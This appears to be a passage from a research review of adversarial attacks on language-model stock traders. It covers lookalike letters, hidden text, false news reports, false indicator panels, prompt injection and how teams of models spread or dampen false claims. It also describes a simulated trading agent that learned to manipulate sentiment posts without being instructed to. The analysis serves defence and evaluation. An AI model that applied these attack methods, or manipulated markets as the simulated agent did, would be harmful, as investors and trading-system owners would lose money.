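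Models don't reliably make such checks on their own. When Zhang and Stadie examined the models' written reasons, only 4% to 6% questioned whether the false event had happened. Asking a model to judge each passage separately didn't solve the problem, because the models flagged 98% of the false passages but also 46% of the genuine ones. They couldn't look up events that happened after their training.

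A filing can settle some of these doubts, but only about what the company has reported. It can confirm last quarter's revenue, for example, but can't rule out an arrest this morning. Comparing a filing's commentary with its figures can expose an optimistic tone that the figures don't support, and comparing this year's report with last year's can reveal that a warning has disappeared. But because the company wrote all of this material, neither comparison can reveal bad news it has never disclosed.

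## Whether newer models and teams of models are harder to fool

Many of the models attacked in these experiments were small, cheap or several years old, so the models that traders use now may not make the same mistakes. The best evidence comes from studies that tested more than one model on the same texts.

### Lookalike letters and hidden text on ten models

Rizvani and colleagues replaced FinBERT in their trading system with nine other models and repeated both invisible attacks. FinGPT and FinLLaMA are finance models, and the other seven are general-purpose. The table shows how often each model matched a headline to the right company before and after the swap to Cyrillic letters, and how often the hidden phrase about losses and layoffs reversed its reading of the sentiment.

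| Model | Right company, normal letters | Right company, lookalike letters | Sentiment reversed by hidden text |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 96.7% | 88.4% | 40.0% |
| GPT-5 | 94.5% | 50.0% | 43.0% |
| o3 Pro | 95.0% | 46.4% | 86.4% |
| GPT-4o | 94.9% | 36.0% | 45.0% |
| "4o-mini-high" | 94.4% | 35.7% | 80.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 89.4% | 14.1% | 46.0% |
| FinGPT | 93.2% | 12.8% | 84.0% |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | 91.3% | 12.1% | 86.0% |
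| FinLLaMA | 90.9% | 11.2% | 85.0% |
| FinBERT | 90.0% | 0.9% | 65.6% |

Only o3 handled lookalike letters well. Rizvani and colleagues attribute this to reasoning, because o3 works through a problem in writing before it answers and can detect the Cyrillic letters as it does so. But GPT-5 and o3 Pro, a version of o3 that spends more computing time on each answer, are also reasoning models, and both failed about half the time. The model listed as "4o-mini-high" is probably o4-mini-high, another reasoning model, and it did no better than GPT-4o, which answers directly. Reasoning may help, but it isn't enough. A filter that converts the letters back works with any model.

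The hidden-text figures for GPT-5, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini are hard to interpret. The hidden phrase is about layoffs, so it should lower the scores, yet the average score changed by only −0.10, −0.04 and +0.02. GPT-5 reversed its score on 43% of headlines. If every reversal was between 1 and −1 and the other scores stayed the same, the average change of −0.10 means that 24% of headlines went from positive to negative and 19% went from negative to positive. A phrase about layoffs can't explain the second group. These models may score the same headline differently from one run to the next, which the researchers could have measured by scoring the unaltered headlines twice. For o3 the average change was −0.90, about what a real effect on 40% of headlines would produce. GPT-5 may therefore resist hidden text better than o3, despite its slightly higher reversal rate.

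Without an attack, the trading system earned 16.8% with o3 and 19.2% with FinBERT over the 14 months. Rizvani and colleagues see a trade-off between robustness and profit, but a gap of 2.4 percentage points in one backtest is weak evidence that FinBERT is more profitable. A one-day lookalike attack changed the return by an average of 0.5 points with o3 and 4.5 points with FinBERT. The model-by-model results of these backtests need checking. For all nine new models, the share of attacked days that affected the return equals, to one decimal place, the fall in matching accuracy (8.3% for o3 and 44.5% for GPT-5). The first figure is a share of days and the second is based on headlines, so they shouldn't agree so exactly.

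### False reports on GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and GPT-5

Reading Cyrillic letters correctly doesn't protect a model from a false report written in ordinary letters. *Fake News, Real Crashes* describes a test of five effective texts on the original trader (GPT-4o-mini) and two stronger OpenAI models. Each model traded five stocks, with three runs for each combination of text and stock. The table shows how often the decision to buy, sell or hold changed.

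| Text added to the news | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two false reports of events | 100% | 93% | 43% |
| Mood without facts | 53% | 33% | 40% |
| False panel of technical indicators | 20% | 0% | 60% |
| One conclusion attributed to several sources | 53% | 0% | 40% |
| **All five texts** | **65%** | **44%** | **45%** |

GPT-4o never acted on the false panel or the false agreement between sources. The researchers attribute this to a stronger model detecting that both conflict with the genuine indicators in the same prompt. But GPT-4o acted on the false event reports almost as often as the smaller model did. No figure in the prompt conflicts with a report that the chief executive was arrested overnight.

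GPT-5 doesn't fit this explanation, because it is newer than GPT-4o but the false panel still changed 60% of its decisions. That figure comes from only five stocks, so each one accounts for 20 percentage points. Users also can't turn down the randomness in GPT-5's answers, so some of the changes may have happened by chance. A control test ruled this out only for GPT-4o-mini.

GPT-5's lower rate for false event reports may not mean it is harder to fool. The reports never changed its decisions on Apple and Microsoft, where it had no position and planned no trade. Both reports were bad news, so GPT-5 may have treated them as true and still made no trade because it had nothing to sell. GPT-4o-mini often answered "sell" in that situation. On the other three stocks, where GPT-5 could act on bad news, the false reports changed about 72% of its decisions.

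### The effect of labelling the false item

Those tests kept the label marking the false text as adversarial. GPT-4o-mini had been easier to mislead when the researchers removed the label and moved the text from the end of the news to the top. They repeated that comparison on three other models, using the same 12 false event reports. Each figure comes from 108 runs on three stocks.

| Model | Labelled, at the end | Unmarked, at the top |
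|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 34% | 60% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 70% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 67% | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 46% |

Claude changed 0% of its decisions when the text was labelled as an attack, which was the right response. But without the label, it changed nearly half of them. Someone who had run only the labelled test would have concluded that Claude was immune.

The label may not explain the whole difference, because the report's position also changed. Language models can give more weight to the beginning of a text, so some of Claude's 46 points could come from moving the report to the top. Testing two more versions, one labelled at the top and one unmarked at the end, would separate the two effects. GPT-4.1-mini gave the same result in both forms, so not every model is strongly affected by the label or the position.

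This also weakens the comparison between GPT-4o and GPT-5. Both received labelled texts, and their scores partly depend on how much the label affected each model. If it affects GPT-5 as it did Claude, GPT-5's rate in an ordinary feed could be far above 45%.

The 12 reports were the ones that had worked best on GPT-4o-mini, yet in both forms they changed more of GPT-4.1-mini's and Gemini's decisions than GPT-4o-mini's. False news that fools one company's model can evidently fool another's without adjustment, unlike most of the film reviews that Jin and colleagues altered.

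### One headline and three models from 2026

In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026), the same two researchers tested newer models from OpenAI (gpt-5.6-luna), DeepSeek (deepseek-v4-flash) and Google (gemini-3.5-flash). Each model managed 300 shares of Microsoft, JPMorgan or Exxon Mobil and decided whether to buy, sell or hold.

The test used 108 market snapshots, one for every combination of three stocks, nine price changes, two purchase conditions and two news conditions. The price changes over the last five minutes ranged from −6% to +6%. The shares were either newly bought or 3% below their purchase price. The news was either empty or contained one unsourced report that the SEC was investigating the company over accounting irregularities. Each model answered each snapshot three times.

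With the headline, DeepSeek and Gemini sold every time and Luna sold 77% of the time. When they sold, they nearly always sold the whole position. Luna never traded without the headline, so the headline must have caused its sales. The other two sometimes sold because of prices alone. Without a headline, DeepSeek sold in 89% of cases when the price had just fallen 6% and the position was losing money.

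In the earlier wording test, GPT-4o-mini ignored an unsourced report of an arrest. Here, three newer models responded to an unsourced report, which limits what the earlier test can prove. The newer models owned shares they could sell and had no other news to consider, which could explain the different results.

An investor who trusted the report might reasonably sell, so the sales don't prove that the models misread it. But the price was one clue to the report's accuracy, because fresh news of an accounting investigation would normally lower it. DeepSeek and Gemini sold even when the price had risen 6% in five minutes. The rise didn't prove the report false, because the snapshot didn't state when the report had appeared, but it might have justified not selling everything.

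Wang and Saxena also replayed four real hoaxes. All three models sold all their shares every time they received the false press release about Emulex, which the researchers had rewritten to name the stock in the test. DeepSeek sold in 99% of cases and Gemini in 96% after the false tweet about explosions at the White House, and a false report of an explosion at the Pentagon had nearly the same effect. Luna held its shares in 318 of its 324 answers to those two hoaxes, and in 307 of them it wrote that the report needed confirmation. After a fake 2022 tweet about the drug company Eli Lilly, Gemini sold in 97% of its answers, DeepSeek in 25% and Luna in none.

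Luna's answers are the best evidence in these studies that a model can discount a dramatic claim. Luna held its shares after reports of explosions, but it usually sold after reports about a company's accounts, which are a more practical choice for someone who wants to move one company's share price.

Testing models on famous hoaxes can make them look more sceptical than they are. The White House tweet originally named Barack Obama, but the researchers had changed this to "the President". With Obama's name restored, Gemini sold in only 28% of cases, and most of its other answers mentioned the 2013 hack or called the report a hoax. Gemini had apparently recognised the tweet from its training data, which wouldn't contain a new hoax.

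### Prompt injection and the strongest models of 2026

Progress against prompt injection is easier to document, because developers now report it in system cards, which describe a new model's abilities and risks. In late 2025 the results were still poor. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, a single strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time against Anthropic's Opus 4.5 in a test by the security firm Gray Swan. The rate rose to 33.6% after ten attempts and 63% after 100. If each attempt had independently had a 4.7% chance of success, the rate after 100 would have been 99%, so the model must have resisted some attacks consistently. Rates for competing models reached 92%.

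Results in 2026 were much better. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5 reports the lowest attack success rate of any model up to then on a Gray Swan benchmark. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives a rate of 2.0% after 15 attempts for Opus 5, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. In Anthropic's own tests of Opus 5 as a browser agent, no attack succeeded in any of 129 scenarios. If those scenarios were independent, the true rate for attacks of that kind is probably below 3/129, or 2.3%. The Gray Swan tests changed between 2025 and 2026, so the exact improvement can't be calculated by comparing the two years' results.

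Some recent models do worse. Wang and Saxena cite a benchmark on which planted instructions succeeded 10.7% of the time against Claude Opus 4.6, 27.2% against GPT-5.3-Codex and 29.6% against Gemini 3.1 Pro. With instructions that attackers had refined on other models, the success rate reached 63.3% for GPT-5.4 and 92.6% for Gemini 3 Pro.

None of these tests involved trading. Better resistance to planted instructions helps a language-model trader less than it helps a browser agent, because false news was already a much greater threat to the trader than planted instructions were. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports better resistance to prompt injection than Sonnet 4.6 had. Sonnet 4.6 changed 46% of its decisions after unmarked false reports, but those reports contained no instructions, so the improvement doesn't show whether Sonnet 5 would do better on them.

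No one appears to have published a test that gives false financial news to the strongest models of late 2026. Related findings are mixed. When Zhang, Jiang and Lu gave GPT-6 Sol both sources' records, it always sided with the more reliable source. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review of the two models' system card, reports better resistance to planted instructions but lists accepting unverifiable claims of authorisation as a relative weakness of Mythos 5.1. Such claims concern permission to act rather than news, but they present a similar problem because the model has to decide whether to accept a statement it can't check.

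### Chains, panels and debates

A team of models could be harder to fool than a single model if each examined different evidence and a false item reached only some of them. The team could also be easier to fool, because a claim that three models repeat looks better supported than a claim in one headline.

*Fake News, Real Crashes* compares a single trader with three kinds of team, using five texts and eight stocks. In the chain, a news analyst reports to a risk evaluator, who reports to the trader. In the star, three analysts assess the company's business, its price pattern and the market mood, and an aggregator combines their views for the trader. In the debate, three analysts exchange opinions for two rounds, and the trader reads the whole discussion. The false text changed the trader's decision in 75% of runs with the single trader, 28.5% with the chain, 9% with the star and 74.5% with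 the debate.

In all three arrangements, the false claim appeared in at least one analyst's output in every run. In the star and the chain, it reached the trader in a cautious summary, and the trader usually did not act. In the debate, the analysts adopted the claim and seemed to confirm one another, although they had all got it from the same item.

A team that rarely trades would also have a low success rate. The researchers checked for this by comparing each team's decisions with those it made on unaltered news, which gave 31% for the chain, 9.5% for the star and 83.5% for the debate. The check is limited because the star and the single trader each planned only one trade in eight.

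A more important missing control is a test of how often the star acts on true reports of events. It acted on false ones in 12% of runs. If a true report of an arrest read the same as a false one, the star would presumably ignore it just as often, so its owner may lose most of the benefit of trading on breaking news.

### Why two studies of teams disagree

Na, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Poisoning Agentic Alpha*, conclude that no team arrangement is inherently robust. They tested four teams on Bitcoin and four large American stocks over 61 trading days in early 2026. Every team had a market analyst, a social media analyst and a news analyst. The table shows the results when false articles replaced 10% of the news analyst's feed. Each figure is the share of days on which the team adopted the attacker's chosen action, leaving out days when it would have done so without the attack.

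| How the team decides | GPT-4.1, pushed to sell | GPT-4.1, pushed to buy | Qwen3, pushed to sell | Qwen3, pushed to buy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0.7% | 44.2% | 4.1% | 43.4% |
| Analysts revise after reading one another, then average | 1.7% | 14.2% | 29.0% | 85.4% |
| Chain | 5.2% | 41.6% | 23.2% | 77.6% |
| One model combines all three reports | 5.6% | 23.6% | 16.7% | 66.7% |

Majority voting gave GPT-4.1 almost complete protection against false bad news but the least protection against false good news, because of how the other analysts voted. One misled analyst who says "buy" loses the vote if both honest analysts say "hold", but wins it if either of them already wants to buy. At least one honest analyst already wanted to buy on 44.6% of the days that counted, which is close to the attack's 44.2% success rate. When the attacker misled two of the three analysts, the success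 rate rose to 68.7%.

When team members revised their reports after reading one another's work, the GPT-4.1 team became the hardest to push into buying, but the Qwen3 team became the easiest to push into selling. Sharing reports can weaken the influence of a false report or spread it, depending on the model. Qwen3's figures for buying are less certain because its decision was already to buy on most days, which left only 45 to 106 cases to test.

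Sua, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Contagion on the Trading Floor*, reach a more hopeful conclusion, that well-designed teams can dampen an attack. They planted negative posts about Apple among the posts that a social media analyst read, while a news analyst and an analyst of the company's accounts received genuine material. They then measured the shift in each forecast:

shift = average of (forecast with the attack − forecast without it)

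When planted negative posts made up 75% of the total, a single GPT-4o-mini trader's forecast shifted by −1.39. In a basic team, the social media analyst shifted by −1.41, but the coordinator, which combined the three analysts' views, shifted by only −0.59. The best design had three coordinators, each focused on a different pair of analysts, and a fourth that combined the coordinators' views and gave less weight to outliers. Its final forecast shifted by −0.40.

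This protection came mainly from the two analysts whose information the attacker couldn't alter. If only one of three analysts shifts, by −1.41, their average shifts by −0.47, which is less than the shift the basic team's coordinator produced. In the best design, the social media analyst shifted by −1.28, so a plain average would have shifted by −0.43, nearly the same as the design's actual result.

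The two studies' results differ less than their conclusions do. In both, teams did better than a single trader. In Na and colleagues' tests with GPT-4.1, attacks succeeded on average 70.2% of the time against a single model and 29.1% to 48.1% of the time against the four teams when the attacker wanted a purchase. Sua and colleagues planted only negative or random posts. The GPT-4.1 teams were also strong against negative news but weak against one-sided good news, which Sua and colleagues did not test. Sua and colleagues' evidence is also narrower, covering one stock in one month of 2021, though a second model, Qwen2.5-7B, gave the same ranking of designs.

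Using different models for different traders did not reduce crashes in a simulation by Wang and Saxena, in which many separate traders owned the same share and received the false report of an SEC investigation. With 200 DeepSeek traders, the price fell by at least 5% in 92% of runs. An even mix of DeepSeek, Gemini and Luna gave the same 92%, because all three models sell on that headline. Differences in timing helped more. With 400 traders, every run crashed when they all took four minutes per decision, but only 13% did when each had its own interval of between one and ten minutes. With 600 traders, that rate rose to 97%.

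### A false fact with nothing to contradict it

A better model can detect a false statement only if the statement conflicts with something else in its prompt or training data. Cyrillic letters conflict with the normal spelling of a company's name, a false panel conflicts with the real indicators, and a drug approval for Netflix conflicts with general knowledge. Better reading and reasoning should reduce all of these failures, although GPT-5's result on the false panel suggests uneven progress. A false report that a chief executive was arrested this morning may conflict with nothing in either source. From the text alone, a model can at most refuse to act until it has confirmation, as Luna did with the explosions.

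Published trading systems rarely require confirmation of a news item before acting on it. From 127 papers, Wang and Saxena selected 15 designs for language-model traders that were described in enough detail to assess. None of the 15 both records where a news item came from and requires a second source before acting on it. Seven designs have published code, and none of that code enforces a loss limit or a position limit outside the language model. The code for one of the seven, QuantAgent, lacks the risk agent and the stop-loss that its paper describes. These are research prototypes that can't place real orders, and commercial firms may well have better controls. But a firm that copied one of them wouldn't gain the missing checks by switching to a newer model. The most popular design, TradingAgents, already uses GPT-6 Sol by default.

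In the simulated market, requiring a second source stopped the traders from acting on the false headline, because the researchers assumed no other source repeated it. But the check had to work for nearly all traders. When it failed for a random quarter of 800 traders, the price still crashed in at least 80% of runs. Checking only the sender's name would have done little against the four real hoaxes, which came from a hacked news agency account, fake verified accounts and a press-release service.

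## From a changed prediction to a trading loss

An attack success rate measures how often an attack changes a model's output, but a changed output can lead to a large loss, no loss, or even a profit. The result depends on how much money the system puts behind a forecast, how long it holds the position, what other signals it uses, its trading costs, and which way the price then moves.

### Between the forecast and the profit

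The direct effect of an attack on one trade is

effect = (holding under attack − holding without it) × the share's return − extra trading costs

An attack that changes the model's score can cause a trading loss only if it also changes what the system holds. The trading system that Rizvani and colleagues built buys when a weighted sum of its price forecast and its seven-day sentiment exceeds a threshold. Suppose it forecasts a 1% price rise, with a weight of 0.9, and the sentiment is 0.30, with a weight of 0.1. The signal is then 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.039. A hidden phrase that lowers the seven-day sentiment by 0.2 reduces the signal to 0.019. This prevents the purchase if the threshold is 0.03, but if the threshold is 0.01, the system still buys the same amount, because it puts a fixed fraction of its capital into every position.

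Even when an attack changes the holding, the trader may gain. Xie and colleagues used a strategy that divides its money equally among the shares that StockNet expects to rise. In their illustration, it puts $1,200 into each of ten shares, $12,000 in total. If an attack turns one forecast from "up" to "down", the strategy puts $1,333 into each of the other nine. The table shows the effect if those nine rise by 1% on average.

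| Move in the dropped share | Profit without attack | Profit with attack | Effect of the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| +2% | $132.00 | $120.00 | −$12.00 |
| +0.6% | $115.20 | $120.00 | +$4.80 |
| −2% | $84.00 | $120.00 | +$36.00 |

In the second row, the original forecast was correct and the attack still made money, because the other nine shares did better.

The result of a single flipped prediction is a poor guide to the average cost. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time, the trader stakes $1,200 on each purchase, and shares always move 2% up or down. Each purchase gains or loses $24, so the average profit is (0.6 − 0.4) × $24 = $4.80. If an attacker blocks purchases at random and the money stays in cash, each blocked purchase costs the trader $4.80 on average. Any one of them, however, costs or saves $24, so it would take roughly 100 blocked purchases to distinguish the loss clearly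 from luck.

### Three backtests

Xie et al. and Rizvani et al. ran backtests to estimate the trading losses from their attacks. *Fake News, Real Crashes* describes a third backtest, with the language-model trader built on GPT-4o-mini. The table compares the rules and results of the three backtests.

| | StockNet strategy | Headline system | Language-model trader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting money | $10,000 | $1 million | $10,000, plus $10,000 of credit |
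| Period | Test periods spread over two years | 14 months | Two months |
| Shares | 88 | 10 | 6 |
| Attack | One quoted tweet with one changed word | Every headline about one company on one day | One false item, or a sustained campaign |
| Trading costs | None stated | Commission and slippage | None stated |
| Average change | $3,200 less | 3.67 points less (lookalike letters) or 3.18 less (hidden text) | $1,309 more (campaign to buy) or $309 less (campaign to sell) |

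Slippage is the gap between the price a trader expects and the price the order actually gets.

### The $3,200 from one changed word

The StockNet strategy buys on one day, sells at the next day's closing price, and never bets on a fall. Xie and colleagues write the loss as "75%-43%" of the initial $10,000, which could refer to final values or to profits. Final values fit the wording better, because the paper sets the starting portfolio at 100% and calls the loss "additional". In that case, the strategy turned $10,000 into $7,500 without the attack and $4,300 with it, a 43% reduction in the final portfolio. If the figures are profits, the portfolio ended at $17,500 without the attack and $14,300 with it, an 18% reduction.

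The first reading makes the result much less relevant to real firms, because nobody would have a reason to run a strategy that, even without an attacker, did worse than keeping the $10,000 in cash.

Several features of the simulation probably exaggerate the damage on either reading. If the researchers again attacked only correct forecasts, the attack could never accidentally correct a wrong one. The dataset leaves out days when a share barely moved, so every flipped forecast involves a share that is about to move by at least half a percent. The simulation also has no run with randomly edited tweets, so it can't show how much of the loss comes from a carefully chosen word and how much from adding any tweet at all.

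The test cases come from seven separate periods and make up 13% of the dataset, which suggests that the "two years" include only about three months of actual trading. Within those periods, the strategy reinvests everything daily, so each loss leaves less money for every later trade.

### One bad day in 14 months

Rizvani and colleagues found the average loss of about 3.5 percentage points and the largest loss of 17.7 points in the same set of runs. In each run, they attacked one company's headlines on one day and measured the 14-month return. Without an attack, the system returned 19.22%, or $192,200 on its $1 million. Lookalike attacks reduced that profit by $36,700 on average. The worst case, an attack on Tesla headlines on 28 February 2024, reduced it by $177,000 and left a return of about 1.5%.

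The paper's abstract describes the 17.7 points as a reduction in annual returns, but they are a difference in 14-month returns. The system's annualized return fell from 16.3% to 1.3%, a drop of 15 points.

Some attacks raised the return, by as much as 4.58 points. The published mean change from lookalike letters was −3.67 points, and the mean size of the change, ignoring its sign, was 4.46. Averaged over all runs, gains therefore contributed (4.46 − 3.67) / 2 ≈ 0.4 points and losses 4.1. Since no run gained more than 4.58 points, at least 9% of the attacks must have raised the return.

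These effects are surprisingly large for one day's headlines about one of ten companies. Headlines about all ten companies added only 11.3 points to the system's return over 14 months. If the losses from separate attacks added up, attacking one company's headlines on about three days would cancel that gain.

The changed trade is very unlikely to explain the worst case, a loss of 17.7 points, directly. If each position takes a tenth of the capital and the attack makes the system short Tesla when it would otherwise have held the stock, Tesla's price would have to rise by 88% before the system corrected itself to cause that loss, yet the edited day stays in the sentiment average for only a week.

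Most of the loss must therefore come from later trades. Rizvani and colleagues describe a "cascading effect" in which one wrong decision reallocates money and alters all later trades. The system has limited cash, so if it doesn't buy Tesla today, it has money for something else tomorrow, and the portfolios with and without the attack can then diverge for months. The timing fits this explanation. The test began in February 2024, and the attacks that caused the largest loss (on Tesla headlines) and the largest gain (on Nvidia headlines, one day later) both came at the end of that month, leaving more than a year for the portfolios to diverge. Lookalike letters and hidden text also produced exactly the same loss in the Tesla case, although they change the signal by different amounts. That would happen if both led to the same changed order and then to the same sequence of trades.

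If the later path were pure luck, however, gains and losses should roughly balance, but the losses were ten times as large. The unattacked run may have been lucky, in which case almost any disturbance would tend to lower the return, whether or not it came from an attacker. The researchers could test this by deleting one random headline, or delaying one order by a day, and measuring the average change in return after 14 months. If these harmless disturbances also lower the return by about three points, the figure reflects the fragility of the backtest rather than the danger of the headlines. Comparing the attacked and unattacked portfolios a week after the attack would show the direct loss.

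The paper's report that the lookalike attack changed a trading decision on 100% of the attacked days also needs checking. On a day when the system would have failed to match the only headline even without the edit, it would not have used that headline, so the edit should not have changed its decision.

### A hijacked trader that made money

In the third backtest, the language-model trader traded six stocks daily, and each order was executed at the next market opening. A single false item had little effect, leaving the trader $30 richer on average if it encouraged buying and $125 richer if it encouraged selling.

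Wang and Saxena then kept up the false news for the whole two months. The campaign to prompt buying used false agreement between several sources, and the one to prompt selling used a report of a chief executive's arrest. The table shows how each campaign changed the trader's final balance.

| Company | Campaign to buy | Campaign to sell |
|---|---|---|
| Apple | −$698 | +$45 |
| Microsoft | +$503 | $0 |
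| Alphabet | +$668 | −$783 |
| Meta | +$823 | +$353 |
| Micron | +$4,904 | −$799 |
| Devon Energy | +$1,654 | −$670 |
| **Average** | **+$1,309** | **−$309** |

Without Micron, the first average falls from $1,309 to $590. With only six stocks and such a wide spread, neither average differs reliably from zero. All six results come from the same two months, so a general rise or fall in the market would have affected all of them.

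The researchers conclude that the attacker controls the trading decision, while the market determines whether the victim gains or loses. The changes in risk support this. During the campaign to make the trader buy, the account's largest fall from a previous peak grew by 7.9 percentage points on average, and by 16.7 points for Microsoft, where the victim made a profit. Each false item led the trader to place about $16,000 in the attacker's chosen direction, although the account held only $10,000 of its own money. A 10% drop in the share price would have lost the owner $1,600, or 16% of that money. The attack is harmful even when the trade is profitable, because the owner never agreed to the risk.

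The market's direction probably mattered in another simulation too. When Sua and colleagues planted posts with random sentiment about Apple, the trading team's forecasts became slightly more optimistic and its monthly return rose by 0.9 to 2.3 points. Negative posts lowered the return by 0.6 to 4.4 points. Both results make sense in a month when the share price rises.

### The victim's loss and the attacker's gain

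When false news stops a fund from buying a share that then rises, the fund misses a profit, but the attacker doesn't receive it. To make money, an attacker has to own the share or bet against it before the victims trade, and the victims' orders have to move its price.

Historical backtests can't measure this gain, because their prices don't respond to the simulated orders. Wang and Saxena instead roughly estimate the price impact of one victim's $16,000 order at $5 to $20 for a thinly traded share, and treat this as an upper limit for the larger companies in their test. At about $10 per victim, an attacker would need 1,000 similar traders to act on the same post to collect $10,000. The attacker would also need capital, a brokerage account and fast execution, which Wang and Saxena's basic attacker lacks. Posting the item costs less than a cent, though the profit is uncertain.

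*Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents* (Byrd, 2025) simulates an attacker who also trades. The simulation replayed real Nasdaq orders through an artificial exchange, so the simulated traders' orders could affect the price. One trader learned by trial and error to increase the value of its portfolio, and Byrd never instructed it to mislead anyone. About every 30 seconds, it chose how many shares to buy or sell and how positive or negative a social media post should be, and a small Llama model wrote the post. A second trader read a sample of posts about once a minute, classified their sentiment with RoBERTa, and traded in the direction of the prevailing sentiment.

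Byrd compared this arrangement with one in which the first trader couldn't post, using 180 trials of each across eight companies and one fund. Averaged over the nine securities, posting raised the first trader's daily profit by 50%, from $533 to $803, and the second trader's loss by 14%, from $17.30 to $19.75. The first trader's gain of $270 was much larger than the second trader's added loss of $2.45.

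Most of the $270 therefore can't have come from the second trader's losses. Some of it may have come from the replayed historical orders, which can't adapt when someone moves the price. Some may be due to chance, because daily results ranged from losses of several thousand dollars to gains of similar size. If the trials were independent, the 95% margin of error on the $270 would be about $390. Byrd used the same trading days in both arrangements, so a day-by-day comparison might be more precise, but the published summary doesn't allow one.

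The profits also came from the same hour of data on which the first trader had trained. In an earlier test without posts, that trader averaged more than $500 on its training data but only $20 on a later period of the same day. The experiment shows how a program that controls both trades and posts could learn to manipulate a market without being told to, but it is weak evidence that the method would be profitable. Comparing the trader with a version that posts random sentiment would show whether it had learned what to write.

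### An earlier attack on price data

Researchers had already misled trading models by altering prices. In *Taking Over the Stock Market*, Nehemya, Mathov and colleagues (2021) attacked three neural networks that used the last 25 minutes of trading to forecast whether a share would rise or fall in the next five. The attacker, who might be a dishonest broker or someone intercepting the broker's data, adds a small pattern of changes to the prices. The same pattern works on data the attacker hasn't seen, so the attacker doesn't need to calculate a new one as prices change.

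Changes of about 0.02% of the share price, or 3.6 cents on shares averaging $141, made the models predict a rise more than 92% of the time on average. Random changes of the same size had almost no effect. A pattern of changes built for one model worked nearly as well on the other two, probably because all three prepared their data with the same code.

The study doesn't measure profit or loss, but its design gives an idea of the effect. Before the attack, the models were right about two-thirds of the time. The test data contained equal numbers of rises and falls, so a model that nearly always predicts a rise is right about half the time. Its owner loses the advantage the forecasts provided but doesn't lose on every trade.

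Nehemya and colleagues suggest comparing prices from several brokers, which would expose a change in one feed. A fund could similarly compare copies of a headline from two suppliers, which would reveal altered letters in one copy but not a false report that both carried.

### What the simulations omit and what has happened in practice

The three main backtests leave out the market's response. Real orders move prices. Other traders may buy a share that has become too cheap, which would limit the damage. But if many victims try to sell at once, the price may fall before most of them can, and each would lose more than a backtest of one account suggests. The backtests also omit the people and automatic limits that might stop an unusual order at a commercial firm.

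Trading costs can matter as much as the forecasts. Yan and colleagues left out fees and slippage. Their trader made 344 extra trades after they rewrote its prompt, which at $1 per trade would have cost nearly 7% of its $5,000.

The real cases that these studies cite involve false news, stolen information and hijacked accounts, not synonyms, lookalike letters or hidden text. The false Associated Press tweet reduced the market's value by $136 billion, but that figure doesn't measure what investors lost. The fall was brief, so the people who lost money were mainly those who sold during it, and those who bought from them gained.

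There appears to be no documented trading loss from an altered word or an invisible edit. That is limited reassurance, because an owner who saw a return of 15.5% couldn't tell from that figure alone that it could have been 19.2%. A firm that has kept its original headlines could look for such losses by cleaning the text and rerunning its models on it. It should compare the orders on the affected days, because a difference in the final return may come mostly from later trades.
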